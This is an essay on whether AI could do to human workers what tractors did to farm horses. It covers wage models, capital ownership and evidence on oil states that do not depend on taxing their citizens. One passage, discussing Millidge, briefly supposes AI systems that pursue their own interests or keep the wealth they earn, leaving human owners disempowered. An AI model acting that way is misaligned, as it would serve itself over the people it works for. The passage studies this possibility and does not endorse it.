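A farm horse ate the crop from about three acres each year, plus pasture grass, whether or not there was work to do. Between 1880 and 1920, draft animals on US farms ate the output of roughly 22 percent of all harvested cropland. A farmer who gave up a horse could sell what those three acres produced and no longer had to feed and tend the animal. According to government estimates, tractors saved 940 million hours of field work in 1944 compared with the annual level in 1917–21, and another 760 million hours of animal care.

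Farmers could make these savings only if the tractor could do everything the horse did, and at first it could not. Olmstead and Rhode describe the gasoline tractors of the 1900s as behemoths, modelled on steam plows. The tractors could plow, harrow and drive stationary machinery by a belt, but they could not weed between rows of growing plants. A farmer who bought one still needed a team of horses for the rest of the season's work.

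Tractors then took over the remaining tasks one at a time. The Bull of 1913 was the first small and agile model, and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced one. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 could cultivate among row crops, and it was among the first with a power take-off, a shaft that drives the implement being towed. Rubber tires, which one manufacturer introduced on its new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling and for work on scattered fields. Within six years 95 percent of new US tractors had them. Better air filters were a less visible but crucial improvement. Roy Bainer, an early adopter who became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that without them an engine lost power and needed its valves repaired within a year.

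By the early 1940s most farms could manage without horses, but most still had them. In 1940, 53 percent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19 percent had both, and under 5 percent had a tractor and no animals. Four out of five farms with a tractor therefore also kept animals. Farms with only a tractor did not become the largest group until the early 1950s.

Falling prices also slowed the switch to tractors. Horses can work for many years, so when demand for them drops, the existing ones get cheaper until someone finds them worth using. After adjusting for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915, a drop almost as steep as that in tractor prices. Feed became cheaper too, because tractors increased the supply of crops and reduced the number of animals eating them. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. The spread of tractors thus made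 horses more competitive for a while.

Horse prices fell even in places with almost no tractors. In 1925 only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi reported having one, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920. Northern farms and cities were getting rid of horses, and the market for them was national. Records from Caterpillar, a tractor maker, indicate that its California dealers shipped trade-in horses to the South to keep them off the local market. Cheap horses gave southern farmers a reason to put off buying tractors.

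If feed was getting cheaper, it is not obvious why farmers still replaced their horses. In a discussion of *Learning more from horse employment history*, its author suggests that the reason was the other costs of keeping a horse, such as stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Tractors did not reduce these costs, so the value of a horse's work could fall below its total upkeep even while hay was cheap. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on rough figures for upkeep, and improvements in tractors would also have made horses less worth keeping.

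Farmers also changed their farms to suit the tractor, so comparing it with horses on an unchanged farm would have underestimated its value. Around 1916, a third of the Illinois owners who said their tractors paid had taken on more land, about 120 acres each on average. In the Dakotas, 44 percent of adopters did so. Others spread the cost by plowing for their neighbors for a fee. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors were used this way. Using state data from 1920 to 1959, Olmstead and Rhode estimate that 10 percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8 percent, and that owning tractors in turn made farms larger. These state-level estimates cannot show how individual farmers decided, but the surveys are consistent with them.

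### Breeders gave up first

Many earlier studies asked at what farm size a tractor became cheaper than a team of horses, and most found little difference in cost between the two. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the small gap shows only that the market for horses was working, because prices adjusted until an existing horse was worth keeping. A better test of a technology's future is whether anyone pays to make more of it. They therefore treat the change as capital replacement, in which owners keep using old equipment until it wears out but stop ordering more.

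Getting more horses meant breeding them. Economists use a ratio called Tobin's q, the market price of an asset divided by the cost of producing a new one. Producing the asset is profitable when the ratio is above one, but not when it is below one, because buying an existing one is cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode calculate a version for horses, which they call "Dobbin's q", by dividing the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising a colt. They take their costs from a 1912 government survey of what farmers spent raising a horse to age three, and estimate costs in other years from the prices of grain, hay, labor, land and credit.

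The ratio and the breeding rate fell sharply together in the early 1920s, recovered a little in the mid-1930s and fell again after the late 1930s. A permanent 10 percent drop in the ratio was associated with a drop of roughly 7 to 9 percent in the number of colts relative to the herd, spread over about three years. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there are only 47 annual observations. It is much more certain that breeders reacted to prices, since they had also cut back when horse prices fell in the mid-1890s, long before tractors mattered.

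Births fell before the number of working animals did. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) peaked around 1915. The total herd peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, and breeders were sharply reducing the number of foals by the late 1910s. The number of animals old enough to work, those aged three and over, kept rising until 1923, when it reached 20.7 million. Part of this delay arose because a foal needs three years to grow up and may then work for well over a decade.

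From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm power, apart from a brief rebound at the bottom of the Depression. In 1930 they still supplied 60 percent of the farm power in use. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

Most of the decline before the Second World War happened because old animals died and were not replaced, rather than because of slaughter. In 1940 the herd shrank by 314,000, while federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 horses and mules for animal food. Csorba puts this at 6 percent of the decline. Slaughter made up a smaller share of all deaths, because foals replaced some of the animals that died. It later rose to an average of about 40 percent of the yearly decline from 1948 to 1958. Olmstead and Rhode think that farmers' attachment to their horses kept the earlier figure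 down and slowed the replacement of horses.

Observers in the 1920s saw mixed warning signs. USDA figures published in January 1925 showed that the number of horse colts under a year old fell from 1.20 million at the start of 1920 to 1.11 million at the start of 1924. This 7 percent fall was about the same as the fall in horses overall, so the breeding rate seemed steady. The collapse in breeding is clear in the revised series that Olmstead and Rhode use, but the department compiled that series later. Within a couple of years of publishing the 1925 figures, USDA officials were writing of a shortage of work animals, and by 1931 they reported that breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the herd. The officials treated this as a supply problem, but breeders were responding correctly to a fall in demand.

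Confident predictions that horses would survive were also common. A 1915 tractor sales booklet told farmers that some horses would always be needed for light jobs, which was true given the tractors then on sale. *Mule South to Tractor South* (Ellenberg, 2007) describes a common belief that mules would long remain part of southern farming, but mule numbers plummeted after the Second World War. In both cases, people assumed that the limits of existing machines were permanent.

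Many horses and mules remained on farms after most of their work was gone. In 1956, about a third of US farms used a horse or mule for at least one day, but two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days. About 15 percent of the animals on farms did no work or only carried riders. Csorba found that the average horse-drawn machine covered far less than half as much ground as in 1941.

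The number of horses and mules was therefore the last measure to reflect how far the change had gone. Horse prices, breeding and new investment in horses had all declined by the mid-1920s, when more than 20 million horses and mules were still on farms. Jones is right that a long period of apparent safety can end without much change in the pace of invention, but the farm records do not support the idea that horses disappeared suddenly. Anyone looking for a similar change among people would learn more from hiring and training than from the number still employed.

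## Whether human workers are in the horses' position

A farmer had reason to keep a working horse as long as its work was worth more than its feed, stabling and care. Tractors lowered the value of that work until it no longer covered the upkeep, even though a horse could pull as well in 1950 as in 1910. Likewise, any worker loses their place in the economy when their work adds less value than it costs to keep them.

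Nobody owns people, so whether they have work and whether they can live are separate questions. Employers stop hiring people who add less than the going wage, but the wage can fall, so people can keep finding jobs until it no longer covers food and shelter. After that, they need some other income to live, which horses never had. The comparison therefore depends on how far machines could push wages down and what other income people would have.

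### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply to fears of automation is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if machines are better at everything. This is true. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms in a day, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The machine could write 10 reports in the time it takes to clean a room, while the person could write only one. The person and the machine's owner therefore both gain if the person cleans and the machine writes.

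In the same example, the cost of running the machine limits the person's wage. The machine cleans a room in a tenth of a day, so if it costs $20 a day to run, its owner can get a room cleaned for $2. Nobody will pay a person more than that to clean the room, which takes the person a whole day. The person still gains from the trade, since a day spent writing reports would earn at most 20 cents. But if a day's food costs $5, even the best available job does not pay enough to live on.

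*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology that can replace people in all labor tasks. People will have a comparative advantage over AI in some work, as horses presumably had over engines, and this implies that they will gain by specializing and trading with AI. Anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, but comparative advantage sets no lower limit on that wage.

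### A model with machine labor

How far the wage falls depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2, a 1 percent fall in the price of machine labor relative to human labor leads firms to use about 2 percent more machine labor per unit of human labor. If the two are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite and firms use only the cheaper one.

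Barnett uses a standard production function in which output depends on labor and capital, and in which AGI simply adds to the labor supply. Letting σ vary gives a model that covers both sides of the dispute:

Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

L = (H^r + M^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital such as factories and roads, and L is total labor, which combines human labor H with machine labor M. The exponent of 0.6 matches labor's share of US national income. Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has stayed around 60 percent for over a century. Total labor is (√H + √M)² when σ = 2, and H + M when human and machine labor are perfect substitutes.

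In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output that one more worker produces. The table shows how this wage changes as machine labor grows while capital and the number of people stay fixed. The wage without machines is 100.

| Machine labor per unit of human labor | Wage if σ = 2 | Wage if σ = 5 | Wage with perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 115 | 84 | 76 |
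| 10 | 133 | 61 | 38 |
| 100 | 162 | 40 | 16 |

Extra machines spread the fixed stock of capital more thinly, which lowers the value of every worker. They also make human labor relatively scarce, which raises its value if machines are not perfect substitutes for it. With these exponents, the second effect is larger only when σ is below 2.5, which is one divided by capital's exponent.

Even the favorable case involves relative disempowerment. With σ = 2 and 100 units of machine labor, the wage is 62 percent higher and output is almost 18 times higher, but the share of income that people earn from work drops from 60 percent to about 5.5 percent.

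Fixed capital is a harsh assumption, since higher output would pay for more factories. If capital grows in step with total labor, the wage with perfect substitutes stays at 100 however many machines there are, and with σ = 2 it reaches 1,100 in the bottom row. But the supply of land is fixed. If land accounts for 0.1 of capital's 0.4 exponent and the rest grows with total labor, the wage with perfect substitutes falls to 63 in the bottom row, and to 25 with a million machine workers per person.

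### The exchange between Tabarrok and Barnett

Tabarrok's main objection to Barnett's essay is that it treats AI as a perfect substitute for people. Two inputs are perfect substitutes only if one replaces the other at the same rate in every task. An AI system that can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists is therefore not a perfect substitute, even though it outperforms people at both jobs. Tabarrok also cites estimates that the elasticity of substitution between high-skilled and low-skilled workers is just under 2. If high-skilled workers are not perfect substitutes for low-skilled workers, AI seems unlikely to be a perfect substitute for either.

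Tabarrok infers that more AI labor must raise the physical output of an extra person, though he accepts that the price of that output could fall by more. This inference depends on a further assumption about capital. At σ = 5, people and machines are imperfect substitutes, but more AI labor still lowers an extra person's output if capital is fixed. An elasticity just under 2 is below the 2.5 threshold, but if labor's exponent were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the threshold would be 2, barely above the estimate. The estimate also measures substitution between two groups of people, so it is weak evidence about AI.

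The account of horses is also too simple. Tabarrok describes engines as roughly 100 times better than horses at all their tasks, and therefore close to perfect substitutes. On farms this became true only gradually, as engineers removed the tasks that only horses could do, one at a time. AI developers are trying to do the same with human work, so the elasticity of substitution between people and AI could rise a great deal, whatever it is now.

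Tabarrok's second disanalogy is stronger. People, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital. Food has become very cheap, but farmers still make a living because machines let each of them produce much more. Wages have also risen while the supply of human labor grew greatly, even though each worker was competing with other people, who are perfect substitutes, because technology and capital grew faster than the labor supply.

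Barnett agrees that this could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but doubts that it can last. If productivity grew by just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must therefore eventually slow, and the scarcity of land and energy would then push wages down as AI labor kept growing.

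Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below subsistence, people died, labor became scarcer and wages recovered. If AI can do all the same work, human wages could fall to the cost of running an AI system and stay below subsistence indefinitely. AI operators might also bid up the price of land that people need for growing food. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same competition for land, energy and raw materials as a route to absolute disempowerment.

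Barnett guesses a 1 in 3 chance of wages crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The argument from physical limits does little to support the 20-year estimate, because those limits could be thousands of years away. A crash by 2045 would more likely come from a shortage of ordinary capital, because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the US rail network would be a huge task. But AI could also speed up construction and research, as Barnett acknowledges, so the size of this shortage is very uncertain.

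Tabarrok also expects people's ownership of AI to support wages, because owners will have more money and should spend much of it on goods and services that still require human workers. Google, for example, greatly raised the productivity of office workers, but they spent little of the gain on Google and much more on things like restaurants and healthcare. The extra income from mechanized farming, by contrast, mostly went to things that horses could not provide. Tabarrok says two developments would undermine this optimism. One is fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which would replace people in many jobs but add little to technological progress or incomes. The other is a class of AI-made goods, such as status symbols in virtual worlds, that people cannot produce but that account for most spending.

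Barnett and Tabarrok disagree largely because they mean different things by advanced AI. Barnett's AGI can do every task, including physical tasks and any invented later. Tabarrok has in mind systems with very uneven abilities, which leave people something worth specializing in. Neither essay establishes which kind of AI developers will build, but economists have modelled what would happen to wages in each case.

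### Growth models of full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many small tasks, which machines master in order of complexity. The tasks complement one another, so the economy needs some of each. In the model, automation can raise wages while there are still many tasks machines can't do, because people concentrate on those tasks and have more of everything else to work with. Eventually there are more workers than the human-only tasks require. The remaining workers have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

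Wages can fall abruptly. In one of their examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labor and the tasks are strong complements. Total wages climb ever faster until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They start to fall at around 83 percent, and by 91 percent they have dropped by about 85 percent. As with horses, a long record of doing well alongside machines would have given little warning of the fall.

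Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios, which illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
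| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 as capital catches up |

With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages collapse to about 64 percent below their starting level and stay there, while output grows by 18 percent a year. These simulations leave out general technological progress, which would raise wages along with everything else, and scarce resources such as minerals. When Korinek and Suh give these resources a 10 percent weight in production, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and within 25 years people earn no more than machines.

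Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, allows machines to be much better at some tasks than others, the feature Tabarrok relies on. People then specialize in the work that would take the most computing power to replicate, and their wage can't exceed the cost of that computing power. This is the ceiling from the cleaning example, applied to the whole economy. Uneven abilities affect how high the ceiling is but don't remove it. As computing power grows, output grows but the ceiling does not, so labor's share of income tends to zero.

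Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production is a likely bottleneck, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them, and some supplementary work stays entirely human. Fortune (2026) took this to mean that most jobs may survive because they are not important enough to automate. That is a fair reading, but the jobs survive in the model because they pay too little to justify using computing power on them.

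A more encouraging result of the model is that total wages are higher after AGI than before it. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a small representative group of workers who leave the AGI economy and produce things the old way. If leaving made them better off, they would already be working that way in an efficient economy, so they must earn at least as much by staying as they would by leaving. The proof assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If the group also needs land, it has to outbid the AI economy for it, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then no longer holds.

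Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model and rise in Restrepo's largely because the two compare full automation with different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power at all. Korinek and Suh's model would not show a fall from a starting point without automation either, because wages in it are the same under full automation as under none. Wages are higher in between, when machines do many tasks but cannot do the rest, and that is the situation of workers today. In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) therefore doubt that workers would benefit from a move from partial to full automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

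Thompson and colleagues also doubt that full automation will come soon, because a machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already perform, which estimated that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. They also cite the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI score was then 16 percent and the human average was 62 percent. The best models have since passed the human average, but the argument about cost still holds, because a high test score does not show that AI can do a job cheaply.

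Humans may keep doing some work however cheap automation becomes. Thompson and colleagues observe that people watch athletes partly because the athletes are human. A society might also insist on human judges or priests. In Korinek and Suh's model, enough such "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. The number of these jobs would depend on what people want and will pay for, which the model takes as given.

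### When machines replaced human work before

Tractors displaced farm workers as well as horses, and the workers did far better. The economist David Autor notes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that farming employed 41 percent of US workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. As farming's share fell, workers moved into other jobs. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor and three co-authors estimate that about 60 percent of US workers in 2018 had types of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

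The gains could take a long time to arrive. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per British worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12 percent. Over the following sixty years, wages grew faster than output per worker. Gregory Clark's wage series shows earlier gains, so the length of the pause is in dispute. Allen argues that new technology first raised the demand for capital, which increased the share of income going to profits, and that wages caught up once investors had built enough capital. A bout of automation in Korinek and Suh's model follows much the same course, but wages recover only because a long tail of tasks remains for people to do.

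*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2019) describes how earlier episodes of automation each left large areas of work that only people could do. Machines took over much of the physical labor in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and computers later took over much routine data processing. A farm worker's child could become a machinist or a typist because people can see, talk, handle unfamiliar objects and learn from instruction, and no machine of the time could do all of this.

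New jobs may protect workers less when machines can also learn. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job is usually a new combination of existing tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If machines can already perform those tasks, they may be able to do the new job as soon as it exists. A person might spend years retraining for it, while a developer can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers that run it.

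This is a good reason to think that the farm workers' experience would not be repeated under full automation. It is a weaker reason to expect trouble from AI that can do most but not all tasks, because the remaining tasks could become more valuable, as they did when machines took over weaving and arithmetic. The new kinds of work Autor describes arose while machines were steadily improving, so improvement alone did not make people redundant. Workers' prospects depend on whether any important tasks remain that machines cannot do, or cannot do cheaply.

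Training may decline before employment does, just as horse breeding fell well before the number of working horses did. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to cut back on developing human skills that AI seems likely to match. If they do so too early, they could create the shortage of skilled people that makes AI look necessary. The parallel does not extend to births, because breeders raised horses to sell or work them, while parents do not have children mainly because employers need them.

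### Whether property and votes would protect people

Low wages alone would not put people in the horses' position, because people own houses, land and shares, and can vote to tax those who own more. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that full automation will collapse wages but still leave most people vastly better off, since wages are only one source of income. The essay was published on the site of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labor and so has an interest in that conclusion. But an economy that produced far more would have enough to support everyone.

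It is less clear who would receive the income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the paper's economic argument unconvincing because people would keep earning income from capital, but acknowledges that only a small fraction of people own much of it. Capital would then protect only those people from disempowerment, and others would depend on them.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that even owners of capital would lose out in relative terms. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocracies owned most of the capital in their societies and controlled politics. Industrialization needed enormous investment, so they seemed well placed to profit. Within one or two centuries they had a minor role at best, even in countries that had no revolution.

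In Millidge's explanation, a landlord knew what a field could yield and could therefore charge a tenant nearly all the surplus. Landlords had little idea what a factory on the same land would earn, and they competed with one another, so they charged the market rent and the industrialist kept the rest. Most of the growth was also in new companies, which often reinvested their own profits and did not need the aristocrats' money. Today's shareholders could miss out in the same way if new AI-run businesses keep much of what they earn. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems.

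Small losses of this kind compound, but their long-run effect depends heavily on the rate. If the original owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1 percent in each round of growth, about half of that share remains after 69 rounds, whereas at 50 percent per round only about a thousandth remains after ten. Millidge suspects that established owners capture less than half of new value but offers no measurements.

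England is a good test because its aristocracy declined peacefully. The House of Lords lost its veto over budgets in 1911, and industrial and financial fortunes overtook most landed ones. Yet some commenters on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* point out that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. TLIO's *The UK’s 50 biggest landowners revealed* repeats a claim from *Country Life* that a third of Britain still belongs to the aristocracy. The figure is rough, but it suggests that many families kept their land. England's aristocrats lost much of their power but often remained comfortable, so they are a precedent for relative disempowerment. Other commenters reply that looking only at the survivors is misleading, because revolution and land reform destroyed whole aristocracies elsewhere.

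The comparison's main weakness is that the industrialists worked for themselves. One commenter asks what would have happened if the aristocracy had owned some percentage of the capital, and the same percentage of industrialists and workers had been devoted entirely to enriching it. The aristocracy would probably have kept its share. AI systems that reliably serve their owners would be like those loyal industrialists, so the precedent applies mainly to systems that pursue their own interests or can keep what they earn. Millidge thinks there is little direct economic incentive to build such systems, but expects some to emerge through mistakes, malice or a slow drift towards autonomy.

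With loyal AI, ownership might become more secure than ever. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that AI will take over entrepreneurship as well as ordinary work, and that everyone will have equally good AI investment advice. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, making today's inequality permanent. Nobody could rise from poverty by founding a company, as some industrialists did. Whether or not ownership becomes more secure, people without capital are in a bad position and would have to rely on politics.

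The aristocrats' experience is also discouraging here, since they began with control of the political system and lost it. But they lost it to other people, many of whom were gaining the vote for reasons that historians dispute. Millidge expects human political power to last longer than human economic power, and thinks growing welfare states would probably distribute much of the new wealth. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political influence. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Either policy requires a government that still answers to its voters after it stops depending on their taxes.

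## Oil states and governments that do not need to tax their citizens

Some governments already depend much less than most on their citizens' taxes. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) lists Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain, Libya and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose governments have at times drawn more than half their revenue from oil. None of them is a democracy, but none was a democracy before it had oil either, and Norway has a lot of oil and a very secure democracy. Political scientists have therefore spent decades studying whether oil itself hinders democracy.

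### Rentier theory

A rent is income well above the cost of producing something, such as the income from oil that costs $10 a barrel to pump and sells for $70. In 1970 the economist Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi, who edited an influential 1987 book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani, added that the rents must go directly to the state and that only a few people can be involved in producing them. A country that exports copper can meet this definition, but one that exports coffee usually cannot, because coffee farming employs many people and the earnings go to private growers.

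The theory's best-known mechanism is taxation. Historians of early modern England and France argue that people demanded representation when monarchs tried to tax them. A government with enough oil money can tax lightly or not at all, and so avoid provoking that demand. One study that Ross cites found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to local merchants. Another linked greater pressure for political representation in Jordan in the 1980s to a fall in foreign aid. John Waterbury disputed the mechanism, arguing that harsh taxation in the Middle East had set off revolts but had not led people to press for democracy.

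Oil money also gives rulers more to spend on staying in power. They can buy support with jobs and subsidies, crowd out independent business groups and associations that might organize opposition, and pay for larger security forces. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

### How the argument moves from oil to AI

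Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. If AI systems do most of the work, most taxable income will come from the companies that run them, and the government will gain more from helping those companies than from educating its citizens. It would also lose less by ignoring voters or withdrawing civil liberties.

Redistribution would not restore the leverage citizens had when the state depended on their taxes. Citizens who live on state payments depend on the state for their income, which gives it more leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting a burden, in which people solve an economic problem by relying more on government at a time when government has less reason to serve them.

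Other writers argue that AI resembles oil more than the steam engine, because developing it takes enormous capital, a few companies and states control it, and its owners can earn a great deal while employing few people. Companies would face the same incentives as governments. Companies now offer high salaries and benefits to attract skilled staff, and would have no reason to do so if they stopped needing staff. A state that taxed AI heavily to support everyone might also fall behind rivals that did not.

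On this view, AI would have a stronger effect than oil because oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. They also expect the oil to run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them. Proponents think a country could escape this effect mainly through democratic institutions strong enough to control the new wealth, or through an economy in which ordinary people remain productive.

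### What happened in oil states

Before 2001, the evidence for rentier theory came mostly from case studies of the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian. Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. The analysis controlled for income, religion, past regime and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ross estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost 1.5 points because of its oil. As the theory predicts, mineral exports had a similar effect and agricultural exports did not.

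Ross's tests of the mechanisms were cruder and gave weaker results. If low taxes explain part of oil's effect, that effect should shrink once the analysis accounts for taxes. It shrank by 17 percent, compared with 7 percent when the analysis accounted for government spending and 6 percent for military spending. Higher taxes were also associated with more democracy, but the association faded after two or three years.

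The effect of oil was much smaller in richer countries. In the model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people was associated with a loss of 0.93 points if the average income was $800, and 0.16 points if it was $8,000. This is mildly reassuring for the rich democracies where AI may bring in the most revenue, although the model cannot separate the effect of wealth from the effects of other things that tend to accompany it.

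Ross's main results came largely from comparing countries with one another, so they could reflect other features that oil states share. Ross reported in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis compared each country with itself over time.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred a 2011 study on that kind of comparison, using data going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy seemed to decline as resource income grew in only eight of them. The two tended to rise together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

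Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and raised two objections. One was that oil states had become more democratic, but much more slowly than the rest of the world. This suggests that oil probably did not help them democratize and may have hindered them.

The other objection was about timing. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it.

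Andersen and Ross still found the later effect when they compared countries with themselves over time, but its size depends heavily on which year they treat as the turning point. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the turning point was 1980, and by 4.7 points if it was 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because the averages include democracies, where oil seems to have little effect. They also acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalization was the cause, because oil prices soared in the same decade and would have enriched these governments even under the old contracts.

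Later work mostly supports Andersen and Ross. Lall used a statistical method to fill gaps in the data and also found a negative relationship only after the nationalizations. Politics may affect how much oil a country produces, so Cassidy (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, predicted production from the kinds of rock basin in which petroleum can form. Politics has no influence on where those basins are. Cassidy found that oil holds back democracy and the development of a state's ability to raise taxes. But oil raised income per person without significantly harming the rest of the economy, which counts against the common view that resource wealth usually makes countries poorer.

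A more direct test is what happens when oil income falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, the countries' democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and pro-democracy protests and electoral competition increased. Something else that happened around the peak could explain the rise, but democracy scores had not moved unusually in the decade before. This is probably the best evidence that governments become more accountable when they lose an independent income.

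The wider literature is less consistent. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined earlier studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that was large enough to matter but varied by region and type of institution. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, suggest that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier. Oil has probably helped authoritarian governments survive since the late 1970s, but how much it has helped, and how much of that effect is due to low taxes, is much less certain.

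### Norway, Botswana and what came first

Resource wealth could help dictatorships survive without turning democracies into dictatorships, and the case for gradual disempowerment needs something closer to the second effect. *The Political Resource Curse*, by Wiens, Poast and Clark, tested the two effects separately with data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. For a dictatorship as dependent on resources as Saudi Arabia, a lasting 10 percent increase in that dependence cut the chance of being a democracy ten years later from 5 percent to about 2.3 percent. Greater dependence made no appreciable difference to whether democracies survived.

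According to Wiens and colleagues, democracy survived large oil revenues in Norway, Britain, Canada and the United States because citizens could already monitor and remove their leaders when the money arrived. Leaders therefore could not freely spend it on entrenching themselves. However, every country in the study's most resource-dependent group was a dictatorship, so the evidence that democracies survive resource wealth comes from democracies that still got most of their income elsewhere.

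Norway illustrates this limit. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest, capable civil service decades before it found oil. Its national oil fund now holds well over $300,000 per citizen, but oil supplies only about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and Norwegian workers and businesses pay much of the rest. Norway shows that strong institutions can control a huge windfall while the government still needs its people.

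Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, and prospectors found its first major diamond deposit the following year. By 1995 its mineral exports equaled 35 percent of its economy, the highest figure on Ross's list. Tswana chiefs had long consulted public assemblies, and the country has held regular elections since 1965, so a country does not need Norway's wealth or long democratic record to avoid dictatorship. But the ruling party did not lose an election until 2024, when it left office peacefully, and before then nobody knew whether it would give up power if it lost.

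Broader comparisons also suggest that earlier institutions matter. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that the level of democracy in countries that passed their peak of oil discoveries was on average 8 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, but finds no significant change in India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic. In a study of 100 developing countries, Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found apparent evidence of a resource curse when they left earlier institutions out of the analysis. Yet strong institutions do not seem strictly necessary for democracy in an oil state. Timor-Leste became a stable democracy despite weak institutions and extreme dependence on oil, apparently in part because its main parties were committed to democracy.

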